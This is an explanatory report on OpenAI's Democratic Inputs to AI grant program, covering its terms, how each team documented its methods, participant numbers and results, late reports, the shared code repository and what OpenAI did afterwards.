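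The open-source rule covered only what a team developed for the project, so it presumably excluded existing tools. Collective Dialogues, for example, ran on Remesh, a company's platform, so repeating the published process would require access to Remesh as well as the team's code. The rule also let OpenAI use the new work without paying again, though its competitors could use it too.

The call mentioned further conditions in the Grant Terms and in any other agreements that OpenAI might ask winners to sign. The Grant Terms don't appear to be public, so it is unclear who owned the work before its release, whether OpenAI paid in installments, and what the teams could say in public. OpenAI can't have insisted on complete silence, since Rappler launched its project at a public summit in September.

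### What OpenAI added during the program

OpenAI wrote in its review that the teams received "hands-on support and guidance", but gave little detail. Much of this support was probably by video call, since an OpenAI speaker at Demo Day was pleased to meet the teams in person and "not be constrained by Google Meet".

OpenAI also encouraged the teams to document their work in process cards and run reports. A process card describes a method in general, and a run report describes one use of it. For Collective Dialogues, a card would cover the steps shared by all its consultations, while a run report might record that its medical advice consultation had 1,500 participants and cost $12,000. OpenAI said these documents helped teams improve their prototypes faster and see where they could combine prototypes.

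The front page of the program's code repository doesn't link to the teams' own cards, but other developers have published theirs. AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) covers Talk to the City, a tool that uses a language model to sort and summarize large numbers of written opinions. The card lists the tool's intended users and uses, its inputs and outputs, and the settings a user can change. It rules out some uses, such as votes that require identity checks. One of its assumptions is that whoever runs the tool can survey a reasonably representative sample.

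The card also reports the tool's errors. In a trial using interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan, Talk to the City extracted 529 claims, and reviewers flagged or removed 4.91% of them, or about 26.

However, developers fill in their own cards, so a card's usefulness depends on the quality of their testing. Social Protocols' *Process Card* (2024) describes an algorithm for estimating how people would vote on a claim if they had considered every argument about it. Under the heading for evaluation results, it cites only computer simulations.

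Demo Day took place in September, three to seven weeks before the reports were due, so the teams still had time to act on any criticism they heard there. According to OpenAI, the audience included the program's advisors and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers.

At least two teams later addressed problems they had raised there. The Collective Dialogues team had wondered whether its high levels of agreement came from an easy topic, and its final report included a consultation on vaccines. The Generative Social Choice team had worried about yes-or-no approval, and its later pilot used a five-level scale.

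### How the teams measured up

OpenAI's repository has a folder and a link to a report for each of the ten teams. The table covers the three teams with the clearest participant numbers and dates.

| Team | Participants | Public report | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Dialogues | 4,700 in three runs | November 3, 2023 | Both in OpenAI's repository |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | 500 | October 24, 2023 | Folder in the repository; team announced open data |
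| Generative Social Choice | 200 in its pilot | Preprint by September 2023; pilot results in November | Folder in the repository; survey responses public |

Collective Dialogues had more than nine times the required number of participants, and each of its three runs alone would have met the requirement. In each run, 250 or 300 people discussed an issue, a similar number commented on a draft policy, and another 1,000 voted on the final version. Overall support was 75% for the policy on medical advice, 78% for vaccines and 81% for wars and conflicts. Support for the vaccine policy was 87% among Democrats and 72% among Republicans, so the method found common ground on a divisive issue.

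The figures have some weaknesses, which Konya and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Only 7% of participants were Hispanic, compared with 19% of the US population, and participants were more excited about AI than Americans in general. The facilitators also had a lot of influence. GPT-4 typically drafted 30 to 40 clauses from participants' answers, and the facilitators chose 7 to 15 of them for the initial policy.

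Experts then revised the drafts. Doctors who read the medical policy suggested a ranking of sources, with medical societies' guidelines at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. The team added the ranking, but it received only 64% support, one of the lowest figures in the policy. A clause requiring the AI to make clear that it is not a medical professional received 81%.

The Democratic Fine-Tuning team met the 500-participant minimum exactly. In *OpenAI x DFT*, Edelman and Klingefjord reported a trial with participants sampled to represent the US population. The team chose divisive subjects, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone asking for advice about abortion.

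*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot for the grant in which 100 Americans wrote about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The team drew five statements from the answers, and another 100 people rated them. That makes 200 participants, but the call required at least 500. The repository links to a separate report that the team wrote for OpenAI. If that report covers further sessions, the team may have met the minimum.

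GPT-4's limit of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time was an obstacle to a larger pilot. The answers of 100 people already exceeded it, so the team had a language model condense them. The team had also worked out a version of the method that used random samples of participants and could serve a national audience, but didn't use it in the pilot.

Gölz had said at Demo Day that the method's weak point was its dependence on how well the model understands people. The pilot provided evidence on this. Each participant had rated six example statements, and the team hid one rating at a time and had GPT-4 predict it from the person's other answers. The 600 predictions were typically within one step of the real rating.

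The team checked the five final statements by matching each one to 20 of the new participants. Seventy-five of the 100 said their statement captured their opinion "perfectly", and 18 said "mostly". But four of the five statements stress privacy, and the fifth is about avoiding false information. Few people oppose either, so the method might score much lower on a question like abortion.

The repository's front page doesn't list participant numbers or publication dates for the other seven teams. Any such details are in the individual reports. Recursive Public had at least 250 participants, judging by the votes on its statement about religious traditions. Ubuntu-AI's link leads to an interim report, but the call required a complete report on the prototype and its results, which the team may have published elsewhere.

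OpenAI's review includes one result from Inclusive.AI but not the number of participants. Participants considered a voting method fairer and more democratic if it showed how strongly people felt and gave everyone an equal say. This counts against the team's idea of giving some groups extra voting tokens, although those groups might see it differently.

### Late reports

All three teams in the table seem to have missed the reporting deadline, at least for their full results. The Democratic Fine-Tuning team's organization, now called the Meaning Alignment Institute, has an archive that dates the team's report four days after the deadline. Collective Dialogues was two weeks late. Generative Social Choice had published a preprint about its method before Demo Day, but it ran its surveys on November 1 and 2, so it could not have reported the results by October 20.

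OpenAI doesn't seem to have been strict about the date. In a draft titled *OpenAI x DFT Early Results*, the Democratic Fine-Tuning team wrote that OpenAI would officially publish the report on November 20, and asked readers to be careful about sharing it until then. OpenAI may have extended the deadline for everyone, or accepted private drafts in October and left publication for later. Its posts about the program don't mention waiving any of the four requirements, and the only documented exception it made was for Ubuntu-AI's subject.

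### The shared code repository

OpenAI last updated the repository on March 5, 2024, according to an index that checked it in January 2025. OpenAI's copy of the front page from April 2026 lists the same ten projects.

An automated analysis from May 2025, *openai/democratic-inputs*, counted 42,152 lines of main code in the repository, across 602 files. About half of it is in a format that developers use to build web interfaces, which makes sense because many teams built websites or chat tools for their participants. Only 418 lines are tests, so this is prototype software that would need careful checking before anyone relied on it.

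The analysis doesn't break the code down by team, so a few large web apps could account for most of it. The amount of code also doesn't show whether the code still runs. The Generative Social Choice pilot, for example, used the base version of GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it on human feedback. Anyone who wanted to repeat the pilot would need access to that version or a substitute.

The license is uncertain too. Teddy Lee said in an April 2024 talk that OpenAI had open-sourced the program's code, but the January 2025 index lists no license file for the repository as a whole. The teams may have put licenses in their own folders. If a team did not, people can read its code but generally have no legal right to reuse it, and the team has not met the requirement.

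### What OpenAI promised in return

In January 2024, OpenAI announced it was forming a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers. The team would build a system for collecting the public's views on model behavior and encoding them into OpenAI's models. It would also keep working with the grant teams and run pilots that used their prototypes to steer models. In his April talk, Lee said the team was incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into how OpenAI develops and releases its models, but he did not say which ones.

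OpenAI did not promise to adopt any team's results, or even to respond to them. It had promised more for a separate public consultation on the risks of AI in June 2023. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would consider the results and respond to them. A similar promise would have suited the grant program, because 79% of participants in the Collective Dialogues sessions believed that their contributions would be used appropriately.

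Some of the work continued outside OpenAI. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), builds on the Harvard team's framework. In 2026, DemocracyNext described Jorim Theuns of Deliberation at Scale as the chief executive of Dembrane, which works on public participation. Neither source shows that OpenAI adopted a prototype.
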